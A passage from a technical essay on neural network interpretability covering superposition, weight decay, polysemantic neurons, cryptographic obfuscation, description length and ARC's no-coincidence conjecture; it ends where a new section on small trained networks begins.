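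This encoding is therefore perfect as long as no two features are on together. When two neighbours are on together, both outputs are 1.447. When two features that are not neighbours are on together, both outputs are zero, and the output for the feature between them is 0.447 although that feature is off. The total error is lower when features are rarer, because they are less often on together.

| Probability that a feature is on | Error, two features stored | Error, five features packed |
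|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Packing is the better of these two solutions when each feature is on less than about a quarter of the time. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar change in trained networks, which went from storing two features to four in opposite pairs, and then to five in a pentagon, as the features became rarer.

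In the pentagon, neither of the two hidden numbers means anything alone, but anyone who knows the five directions can read off which feature is on. In a real network, the directions are hard to find, and researchers train sparse autoencoders largely to find them.

### Norm and rank disagree

The pentagon's squared weights sum to 5 × 1.447 = 7.24. The sum is 2 when two features are stored on their own axes, and 5 when all five are stored that way in a five-dimensional layer. Packed features need longer vectors because each has to overcome the bias that suppresses the leaks. So if the layer has a dimension for every feature, weight decay discourages superposition.

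If the network lacks room to represent every feature separately, weight decay can remove superposition only by dropping features. At p = 0.01, packing lowers the expected error by 0.028 but raises the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² by 2.62λ. With these weights, packing therefore increases the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.011. The network without packing is easier to read, but only because it ignores three of the five features.

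A bias towards low rank has the opposite effect. WᵀW has rank 2 in the pentagon, with both nonzero singular values equal to 3.62, and rank 5 in the separate encoding, with all five singular values equal to 1. If a chain of L matrices computes this map before the ReLU, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L Σ σ^(2/L), by the formula for deep linear networks.

| Matrices before the ReLU | Five features packed | Five features separate |
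|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 15 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 20 |

With three or more matrices, weight decay favours the pentagon even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own, provided the features are rare enough that the pentagon's errors are negligible. Weight decay can therefore encourage superposition in a deeper network even though it can reduce it in a shallow one.

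In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control the degree of superposition. They trained a version of the toy model with many more features than dimensions and varied the decay coefficient, including negative values, which make the weights grow. Strong decay gave weak superposition, in which the network stored the most frequent features with little overlap and dropped the rest. With negative decay, the network stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions.

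Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model drops, so how it changes with the width m depends on how common those features are. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap between feature directions. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/m on average, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

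Liu, Liu and Gore found that open language models fit the strong case, so weight decay at its usual strength evidently does not make these models drop features. They measured the output vectors for tokens, which must overlap when a model has more tokens than dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Their result does not show that neurons inside the model overlap in the same way.

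### Neurons shared by accident

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition can cause this, and so can an arbitrary rotation of a linear layer. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) found a third cause, which can occur even when there are more neurons than features.

Their network also reproduces its input through a hidden layer, but only one of the n features is on at a time, and an L1 penalty encourages sparse hidden activations. Let wᵢₖ be the weight between feature i and neuron k. Apart from interference between features, gradient flow changes it at the rate

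4(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢₖ − λ sign(wᵢₖ)

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the second shrinks them all equally. All but the largest weight go to zero, so each feature ends up on whichever neuron happened to have the largest weight for it at the start.

With m neurons, two features choose the same one with probability 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, each feature falsely triggers the other's output, and training tends to push them apart. If the signs are opposite, the false output is negative and the ReLU removes it, so nothing separates them. On this reasoning we should expect about

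n(n − 1)/(4m)

shared pairs. That is 64 pairs for 256 features and 256 neurons, and still about 4 with 4,096 neurons. Further training does not undo a shared pair, because moving a feature to a free neuron means spreading it over two neurons on the way, which raises its L1 norm by up to 41%.

In this model, L1 pressure replaces an arbitrary rotation with one neuron per feature, which makes the network much easier to read, but it also makes accidental sharing of neurons permanent. Lecomte and colleagues found that certain kinds of noise in the hidden layer can do the same. The sharing here is fairly harmless, because a positive activation indicates one feature and a negative activation indicates the other.

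### Two ways to draw a skull

The pentagon stores each feature once, in a fixed direction. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a messier tangle called a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled if changing one behaviour also disturbs others that should be independent of it.

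Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated the networks behind those pictures, occasionally adding neurons or connections. Since pixel positions are the only inputs, plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every position shows everything that neuron does.

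Kumar and colleagues wanted to compare an evolved network with one that gradient descent had trained to draw the same picture. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the irregular wiring of an evolved network that draws a skull. So they rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function, with extra neurons to carry values past the layers that don't use them. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it on all 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps, and it drew a skull that looks the same as the evolved one.

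The networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. It has only 24 distinct activation patterns, which the remaining neurons repeat. The trained network has many more patterns, full of fine, irregular detail, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output, after 12 layers. Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple.

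Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. One weight in the evolved apple swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, every weight produced distortions with no recognisable meaning. The paper shows some of these sweeps, but they published the complete set.

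### Could it be the wrong coordinates?

A trained network might contain the same orderly features in rotated directions. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer of the trained skull along its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The patterns became slightly more organised but were still far from those of the evolved network. They also varied weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then changing one weight. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one again became distorted.

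A difference in symmetry cannot come from the choice of coordinates. If every neuron in a layer has a symmetric activation pattern, so does every weighted sum of those neurons, and rotating the layer therefore keeps every pattern symmetric. Conversely, if even one neuron has an asymmetric pattern, no rotation can make all of them symmetric.

The evidence is weaker on whether the network separates parts such as the mouth and eyes. If a single direction controlled only the mouth, a random direction would almost certainly miss it. The failed sweeps therefore do not prove that the trained network has no such direction, and principal components might not find it either.

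### How far the comparison reaches

These networks are tiny, and each is trained on every pixel of one picture. The task does not reward a network for drawing both halves with the same neurons, since there are no unseen pixels on which a shared method would do better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network on many skulls might unify its representation, but they did not test this.

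The evolved networks are also an unusual standard of comparison. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which reuses these pairs of networks, notes that Picbreeder favours representations in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. Visitors repeatedly chose among mutated pictures, which favoured networks whose mutations produced attractive pictures. The weight sweeps measure much the same property, so the contrast may reflect how exceptional the evolved networks are as much as a defect in gradient descent.

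NEAT itself is probably not the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human choices along the way. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks.

Another difficulty is that the converted, layered network inherits a mixture of activation functions that suited the evolved solution. For example, a neuron that computes a Gaussian of the horizontal position is already symmetric, but gradient descent did not exploit this. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with plain ReLU networks and found the same disorder. But a ReLU neuron that takes the horizontal position as input is always lopsided, so some asymmetry in the first layer of those networks is unavoidable.

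Most importantly for the three-step argument, the study did not vary regularisation. Kumar and colleagues mention no weight decay in their training details, and they list carefully chosen regularisation among the possible remedies. Their result shows that fitting the data from an ordinary random start does not untangle a network, but we cannot infer from it what a minimum-norm skull network would look like. Since minimum norm favours one shared detector over a separate copy for each output, it would probably counteract at least some fracturing.

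### Penalising irregular activations

A follow-up did add a penalty, though not on the weights. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the one that draws the butterfly. This second network is an autoencoder that compresses activations through a very narrow middle layer, of only two numbers in one version, and tries to reconstruct them. The loss for the main network then becomes

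task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The main network can lower this loss by making its activation patterns regular enough to compress. Making the activations smaller does not lower the loss, because the method first rescales each neuron's pattern to a standard size.

In successful runs, the network trained on the butterfly image with the penalty had more symmetric hidden neurons than one trained without it. The results depended on the random start, and the penalised networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Still, this shows that gradient descent can reach more orderly representations of these images. The improvement came from the regularity of the activations, which does not depend on their scale.

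Sheppard and colleagues varied weight decay only in a different experiment, in which a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. They recorded how many training steps the transformer took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half.

| Training | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay of 0.03 | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
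| Best activation penalty, no weight decay | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Best activation penalty and weight decay | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

Weight decay sped up generalisation about 13-fold, and in a run with decay the hidden activations gradually formed regular patterns. That is encouraging, but the experiment did not compare how tangled the networks were with and without decay. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training the skull and butterfly networks with a range of weight decay values and repeating the sweeps.

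### Signs of fracture in language models

No one can plot a language model neuron's activation on every possible input, so Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in the model's behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. A single procedure for addition should not depend on what is being counted. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that does not show whether it had unified its arithmetic or merely learned more special cases.

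Evidence from newer models is also mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which meaning-preserving changes to a prompt lowered GPT-5's instruction-following score by 18.3%. They also cite several studies that found orderly curved structures in language models' activations for counting, days of the week and colours. They suggest that representations of topics with plenty of training data may become unified, while those of sparsely covered topics remain fractured.

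### Most neurons seem to have one main job

Studies of individual neurons in late 2026 suggest that networks' representations are more orderly. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence that first persuaded them that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata trained versions with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

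Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them largely legible at every size. If lack of room caused the mixing, the smaller networks should have mixed more. Their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car. In the pentagon, by contrast, a shortage of room makes unrelated features overlap.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and some 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. Counting poles also makes a shared neuron of the kind Lecomte and colleagues describe look like two clean units, which is reasonable if later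 layers can distinguish the signs.

Many of the remaining mixtures seem to arise by gradual extension, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, although the final set of strings looks arbitrary.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the Gospel of John. The two questions otherwise have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John". An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

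In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure can miss neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

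A description of a neuron is more convincing if it helps predict when the neuron activates. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues report that some are genuinely polysemantic.

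Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. This supports the practice of judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. However, the experiment did not alter one expert that processes every token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other three families of ordinary, dense models showed the same trend, with rises of between 1.4-fold and sixfold. A description of each neuron would therefore still leave a reader with a very large number of interacting parts for every token.

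Routing may account for part of the order in mixture-of-experts models, since an expert neuron can look selective because the router sends it only certain tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router and found neurons almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and notes that routing there depends much less on the identity of the token.

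### How both can be true

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a model uses one group of neurons to add up office supplies and another to add up farm animals. Each neuron has one clear job, so the model would do well in the neuron-by-neuron audits, which count the jobs per neuron. Its arithmetic is still fractured, because the model does the same job in more than one place. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts reach the output by several readable paths is compatible with some fracture of this sort.

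The neuron studies are stronger evidence against entanglement. If most neurons each contributed unrelated concepts, changing one would disturb unrelated behaviours. But an interaction among thousands of neurons could still be entangled even if each neuron is readable, and neither the descriptions nor the sparsity counts rule this out.

A transformer can also have superposition in some parts and clean neurons in others. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which every block reads from and writes to, but not among the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer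 parts than neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

This division fits the earlier results on rotations, in which the L2 norm favoured no coordinates in the residual stream, while the nonlinearity made the individual neurons of the feed-forward blocks special. The order researchers find among neurons therefore need not come from a small norm. It also appears in language models whose pretraining, as far as anyone has measured, does not come close to minimum-norm weights.

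## Obfuscated encodings and the cost of hiding

A reader can often untangle a network's computation by finding the right directions or groups of neurons. For example, one matrix multiplication can undo the rotation of a linear layer. No such simple transformation makes an obfuscated encoding readable. One argument that ordinary training cannot produce such an encoding is that hiding a computation takes extra structure, and training favours small weights. The strength of this argument depends on how we define "obfuscated" and "small".

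### What cryptographers mean by obfuscation

An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a program O(P) that computes the same function, usually making some random choices on the way. Under the strongest definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, having the code of O(P) is no more useful than being able to run P. For every efficient test A that reads the code and answers yes or no, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P on inputs of its choice, yet answers yes almost equally often:

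|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S, running P, answers yes]| ≤ ν(|P|)

Here |P| is the size of the program. "Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with |P|, and ν is a function that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

The definition concerns what someone can learn from the weights beyond what they could learn by running the network, not how hard the weights are to read. Suppose an obfuscator for the networks f(x) = abx replaces every pair of weights with a positive product m by √m and √m. Anyone can work out the new weights from a single run on the input 1, which returns m, so the weights reveal nothing extra and the obfuscator meets the definition. The original weights 2 and 3 do reveal something extra, because no run can show that a is 2. An encoding can therefore be obfuscated in this sense and still be perfectly legible. The worrying cases are encodings of functions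 too complicated to learn by running them.

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can meet this definition for all programs. Their counterexamples are programs that output a secret when given the code of any program that behaves the same way. Someone who has the code of such a program can get the secret by running the program on its own code, but someone who can only run the program has no suitable code to give it.

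The main notion that cryptographers can attain, indistinguishability obfuscation, compares only programs of equal size. If P₀ and P₁ have the same size and compute the same function, then every efficient test D must satisfy

|Pr[D(O(P₀)) = yes] − Pr[D(O(P₁)) = yes]| ≤ ν(|P₀|)

Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction in 2020 whose security follows from well-studied assumptions. Because the guarantee covers only programs of equal size, the obfuscator may return P unchanged if P is the only program of its size that computes its function. To hide more, a programmer first pads P with useless instructions, so that it has many equivalents of the same length, including some that are hard to read.

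Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, in the worst case, people can obfuscate neural networks too, and that someone who sets the weights deliberately can give a network properties that no efficient test detects.

### The argument from cost

Nobody sets the weights of an ordinarily trained network deliberately. The best argument that training will not obfuscate them by accident has three premises:

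1. Obfuscation adds machinery, meaning neurons and connections that the function does not need.
2. Machinery adds norm.
3. Training keeps the norm low.

Known methods of obfuscation return programs far larger than the originals, and the need for padding suggests that this growth is not incidental. But tangling a network's computation doesn't have to make the network larger, since rotating a hidden layer leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

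The third premise already failed for ordinarily pretrained language models, though it is more plausible for small networks with strong weight decay.

How much weight decay penalizes extra machinery depends on the network's depth. In a shallow network, some machinery is penalized. For example, adding two neurons whose outputs cancel can triple the sum of squared weights. In a very deep network, most of this penalty disappears because the minimum sum of squares depends mainly on the function's bottleneck rank, so a function of one variable needs about the same sum of squares whether its graph has a million kinks or none.

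### A norm that counts machinery

A different norm tracks machinery much better. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ResNets and multiplies the absolute value of each weight by its influence on the output. In its simplest form, the measure is

R(θ) = Σ cᵢ, with cᵢ = |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

where the second factor is the root-mean-square size of the derivative over the inputs. It is an L1 norm in which each weight has its own price.

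The reason for this choice is that R limits how far one can prune the network. Multiply each weight by a random whole number with average λᵢ, then divide it by λᵢ. The weight keeps its average value, but if λᵢ is small it usually becomes zero. To a first approximation, the expected squared error of the output is Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ, and on average at most Σ λᵢ weights survive. The best choice makes λᵢ proportional to cᵢ, and an error of ε then requires at most about

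R²/ε²

weights. If R is 10, about 10,000 weights are enough for an error of 0.1, whether the network started with a million or a billion. The surviving weights translate into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size is about the same, apart from logarithmic factors.

The earlier encodings of diag(4, 1), with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, show how much this measure differs from weight decay.

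| Encoding | Sum of squared weights | R |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 10 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 10 | 13.4 |
| Rescaled | 500.05 | 10 |

Unlike weight decay, R penalises the rotated encoding but not the rescaled one, so minimising R would remove a form of obfuscation that weight decay does not.

Jacot also builds networks from circuits by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, each of which takes only a few ReLU neurons. Every output then follows one earlier value at a time, so errors do not grow as they pass through the network, and R is roughly proportional to the number of gates (somewhat more for deep circuits). Pruning this network back into a circuit can square the size. Minimising R therefore guarantees only that the resulting circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. A function that needs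 a thousand gates could end up with a circuit of a million, leaving many extra gates in which to hide other computations.

The proof uses a more complicated version of R, based on the largest activations and on how strongly the output can respond to each layer. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors. It also penalizes abrupt changes, so a step function, which is trivial for a circuit, incurs a large penalty in a network. Jacot suggests that the squared gap may arise only for functions whose best circuits pass through highly irregular intermediate values. Cryptographic computations tend to be of this kind, so the guarantee may be weakest where obfuscation is the concern.

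The simple version of R has another gap because it averages over inputs. A component that acts on one input in a million adds only a thousandth as much to R as it would if it acted on all of them, and one that never affects the output on the training data adds nothing. The rigorous version counts a component's largest effect over the whole range of inputs, but a training run uses only its training data.

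Nobody has proved that gradient descent minimises R, with or without a penalty. Jacot hopes that it does, based on a form of convexity that holds when the number of gates needed for an error of ε grows faster than 1/ε², as it seems to for language models. The complexity of a sum of functions is then at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are. Convex problems have no bad local minima, but this convexity is in the space of functions, while training adjusts the weights. Jacot expects the main difficulty to be proving that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

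Finding the smallest circuit is also hard, and no known method does much better than brute force. Jacot expects training to succeed when the circuit splits into small parts that the network can learn separately. If so, this is a better reason than norm to doubt that training produces cryptographic obfuscation, because a search that adds small useful parts is unlikely to find a large mechanism that does nothing until it is complete. This argument fits ARC's view that such precise constructions are unlikely to arise in training, but it is not a proof.

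### Lower norm, longer description

Description length, the number of bits needed to write down a network's structure and weights, is another measure of its machinery and can rise while the norm falls. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from recurrent networks built to solve simple language tasks exactly. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. Another, called Dyck-1, used correctly matched brackets. They then trained these networks further by gradient descent, with and without an L2 penalty.

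| Task | Network | Sum of squared weights | Bits | Test loss above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's then b's | Exact | 718.73 | 274 | 0.1% |
| | Trained, no penalty | 728.90 | 5,524 | 0.2% |
| | Trained, L2 penalty | 707.86 | 5,610 | 0.3% |
| Brackets | Exact | 104.56 | 148 | 0.8% |
| | Trained, no penalty | 107.30 | 4,876 | 1.0% |
| | Trained, L2 penalty | 100.91 | 4,874 | 4.4% |

On the first task, training with the penalty lowered the squared norm by 1.5% and made the description about 20 times longer. Training without the penalty lengthened it nearly as much, so the penalty did not cause most of the increase. Almost any gradient step turns a short fraction such as 1/2 into a long one, and the penalty did not prevent this.

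The bit count also includes the last digit of every weight. Someone reading the network would probably round the weights first, as Michaud and colleagues did with theirs, and might recover a much shorter description. These figures therefore show that a small norm does not imply a short exact description, but they do not show that the trained networks had become twenty times harder to understand.

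A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the better ones, and stored the weights as fractions throughout. For the a's and b's, they started from a different exact network, with a squared norm of 15 and a description of 139 bits. Selecting for a low sum of loss and L2 penalty reduced the squared norm to 2.92, but the description grew to 600 bits and the test loss rose to 11.4% above the optimum. The description stayed at 139 bits when they selected for a low sum of loss and description length instead.

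On a harder task, predicting the symbols of nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), the two criteria led to clearly different networks. The network selected for description length needed 431 bits and had a squared norm of 25.31, while the network selected for L2 norm needed 1,200 bits and had a squared norm of 15.94. These networks are tiny, and gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly because description length changes in jumps. Still, the results show that even perfectly minimising the L2 norm may produce a longer program than necessary.

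### How a small weight carries many bits

A number's size has little to do with the length of its description. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) encodes each weight as a fraction. A numerator or denominator with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits: d ones to mark the length, a zero, and the digits themselves. With one more bit for the sign, the weight 1/10 takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 57 bits, although its square is about a twentieth of the square of 1/10.

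In principle, one weight can hold a message of any length. For example, we can write each bit of the message as a base-4 digit after the point, using 3 for a one and 1 for a zero. The message 101 becomes

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 ≈ 0.859

and longer messages also stay below 1. Dividing the weight by a thousand reduces the penalty a millionfold without losing any of the message.

Computers limit this trick, because a weight stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient methods would most probably not reach such finely tuned weights, and the noise of training would tend to scramble the last digits. The network's total capacity is a more realistic concern. Seven billion 16-bit weights can hold up to 112 billion bits, and weight decay limits the weights' size without limiting how much of this capacity the network uses.

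Lan and colleagues also found that a trained network may not contain an exact algorithm. They hand-built an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, that handles strings of any length by keeping a running count of a's minus b's. The best network they trained by gradient descent first failed at 73 a's, just beyond the 71 in the longest string of its validation data. Training had only approximated a counter, so someone reading that network's weights would not find an exact one.

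### The smallest program need not be readable

Suppose training did find the shortest program for a function. It would contain no padding and no decoys, but it could still be baffling. Outside leap years, the number of days in month m is

28 + (m + ⌊m/8⌋) mod 2 + 2 mod m + 2⌊1/m⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder of a division. Written as code, the formula takes 22 characters, while the plain list of twelve numbers with commas takes 35. The bracketed part makes long and short months alternate and shifts the pattern in August. But "2 mod m" has nothing to do with calendars. It is there because it happens to be 0 for the first two months and 2 for all the others.

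Anyone can check the formula by trying all twelve months, but the list is much easier to understand and change. To give February 29 days, we edit one entry in the list. No change to a single constant in the formula can do this without making another month wrong. Compression has entangled the months, because they now share parts of the formula.

Exhaustive searches for short machine code find similar tricks. In 1987 Massalin's Superoptimizer searched for the shortest sequence of instructions that returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number. It found a four-instruction sequence that makes no comparisons and relies on the carry bits from additions and subtractions.

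The smallest program can even count as an obfuscation. Suppose an obfuscator replaces every program with the smallest one that computes the same function, breaking ties alphabetically. It turns any two programs for the same function into the same program, so it satisfies the equal-size definition perfectly, except that nobody knows how to run it efficiently. An encoding can therefore be completely determined by the function, as the second step of the argument requires, and still be obfuscated in this sense.

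Small programs can still be easy to read. The smallest program for copying an input is trivial to read, and removing unused parts usually makes a program easier to understand. But the third step needs a justification beyond smallness.

### A reason for every coincidence

Some researchers expect an explanation to exist for a different reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a full proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

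The circuits are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and they map 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. For a random circuit, that would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about

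(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture states that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice and either accepts or rejects, such that:

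- for every circuit with the property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, which V checks. The 99% is essential because if V had to reject all circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC does not believe. NP = coNP roughly means that every true claim of the form "this holds for every input" has a short proof. P(C) is such a claim, so a single bad input refutes it, but confirming it means ruling out every input.

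At 99%, V only has to detect structure that could produce the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. It has the property with probability about 37%, so V must be able to accept it based on the unchanged bits, even though V will sometimes be wrong.

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is surprising in a similar way. Its loss is far lower than a random network's, and ARC wants an account of its structure that fully explains why. People need not be able to understand this explanation, because ARC plans to use explanations in automatic checks, such as estimating how often a network will fail badly. The explanation may also be very large. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post's author expects the explanation to include facts the network has learned, such as that "Obama"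 usually follows "Barack". So even if the conjecture holds for networks, it does not give the third step in the form of weights that a person can read.

### Doubts about the conjecture

The evidence so far is slight. When the researchers randomly chose small reversible circuits that had the property, the reason for it was immediately obvious from the circuit. Larger circuits might behave differently, and the post's author reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

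One objection is that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and many facts about simple programs seem to have no explanation beyond running the program. ARC replies that a reason may be a heuristic argument rather than a proof, and that the principle concerns only events too unlikely to occur even once among all the cases one could have chosen. Ten bits can specify about a thousand cases, so finding an event of probability 1% in about ten of them would be unsurprising and need no explanation. By contrast, the property P is so improbable that we should not expect any circuit to have it by chance.

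*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans toward the view that the conjecture is false, and shows that the conjecture may claim more than it seems to. Under an additional assumption about translating between computational problems, the 99% version implies versions in which V wrongly accepts an arbitrarily small fraction of circuits, although checking may become exponentially slower as that fraction shrinks. An ARC researcher replied that this stronger version also seemed plausible, and that the additional assumption might not hold.

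The conjecture may be hard to prove or disprove. A disproof would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms may not be enough to rule out a circuit that has the property by luck.

### From circuits to networks

Reversible circuits are far from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson study a closer case: when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They find that very wide networks of growing depth do so exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero over a standard normal input.

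The tanh function qualifies, but the ReLU does not, because its average is about 0.4. If two inputs are uncorrelated, their correlation in successive layers of a wide random ReLU network is 0, 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60. It keeps rising towards 1, so with enough layers the network gives almost the same output for every input. Subtracting the average from the ReLU restores the independence.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property it treats as rare is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As written, this property does not seem rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of them does. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, and V could not accept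 all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the entries in each output would make the property rare enough.

They take no position on whether their no-coincidence conjecture is true. They argue that its truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and that its falsity would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. Both versions of the conjecture use random circuits or networks as the baseline and do not involve training. ARC has also approached the question through trained networks, by trying to explain the small ones in its AlgZoo collection.

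Even if true, the conjecture would not rule out obfuscation. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property P for a simple reason. A short explanation exists, consisting of the original circuit, the reason it has the property, and the random choices the obfuscator made. V can run the obfuscator again with those choices and check that it produces the same circuit. The conjecture implies that such an explanation exists, but not that anyone could find it from the obfuscated circuit alone. For a trained network, the closest thing to this missing information is its training history, which is one reason to look for explanations during training.

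## Small trained networks read weight by weight

The third step of the argument is that people can read the encodings a training bias selects. This claim is easiest to test on networks small enough for researchers to examine every weight.

### Adding on a circle

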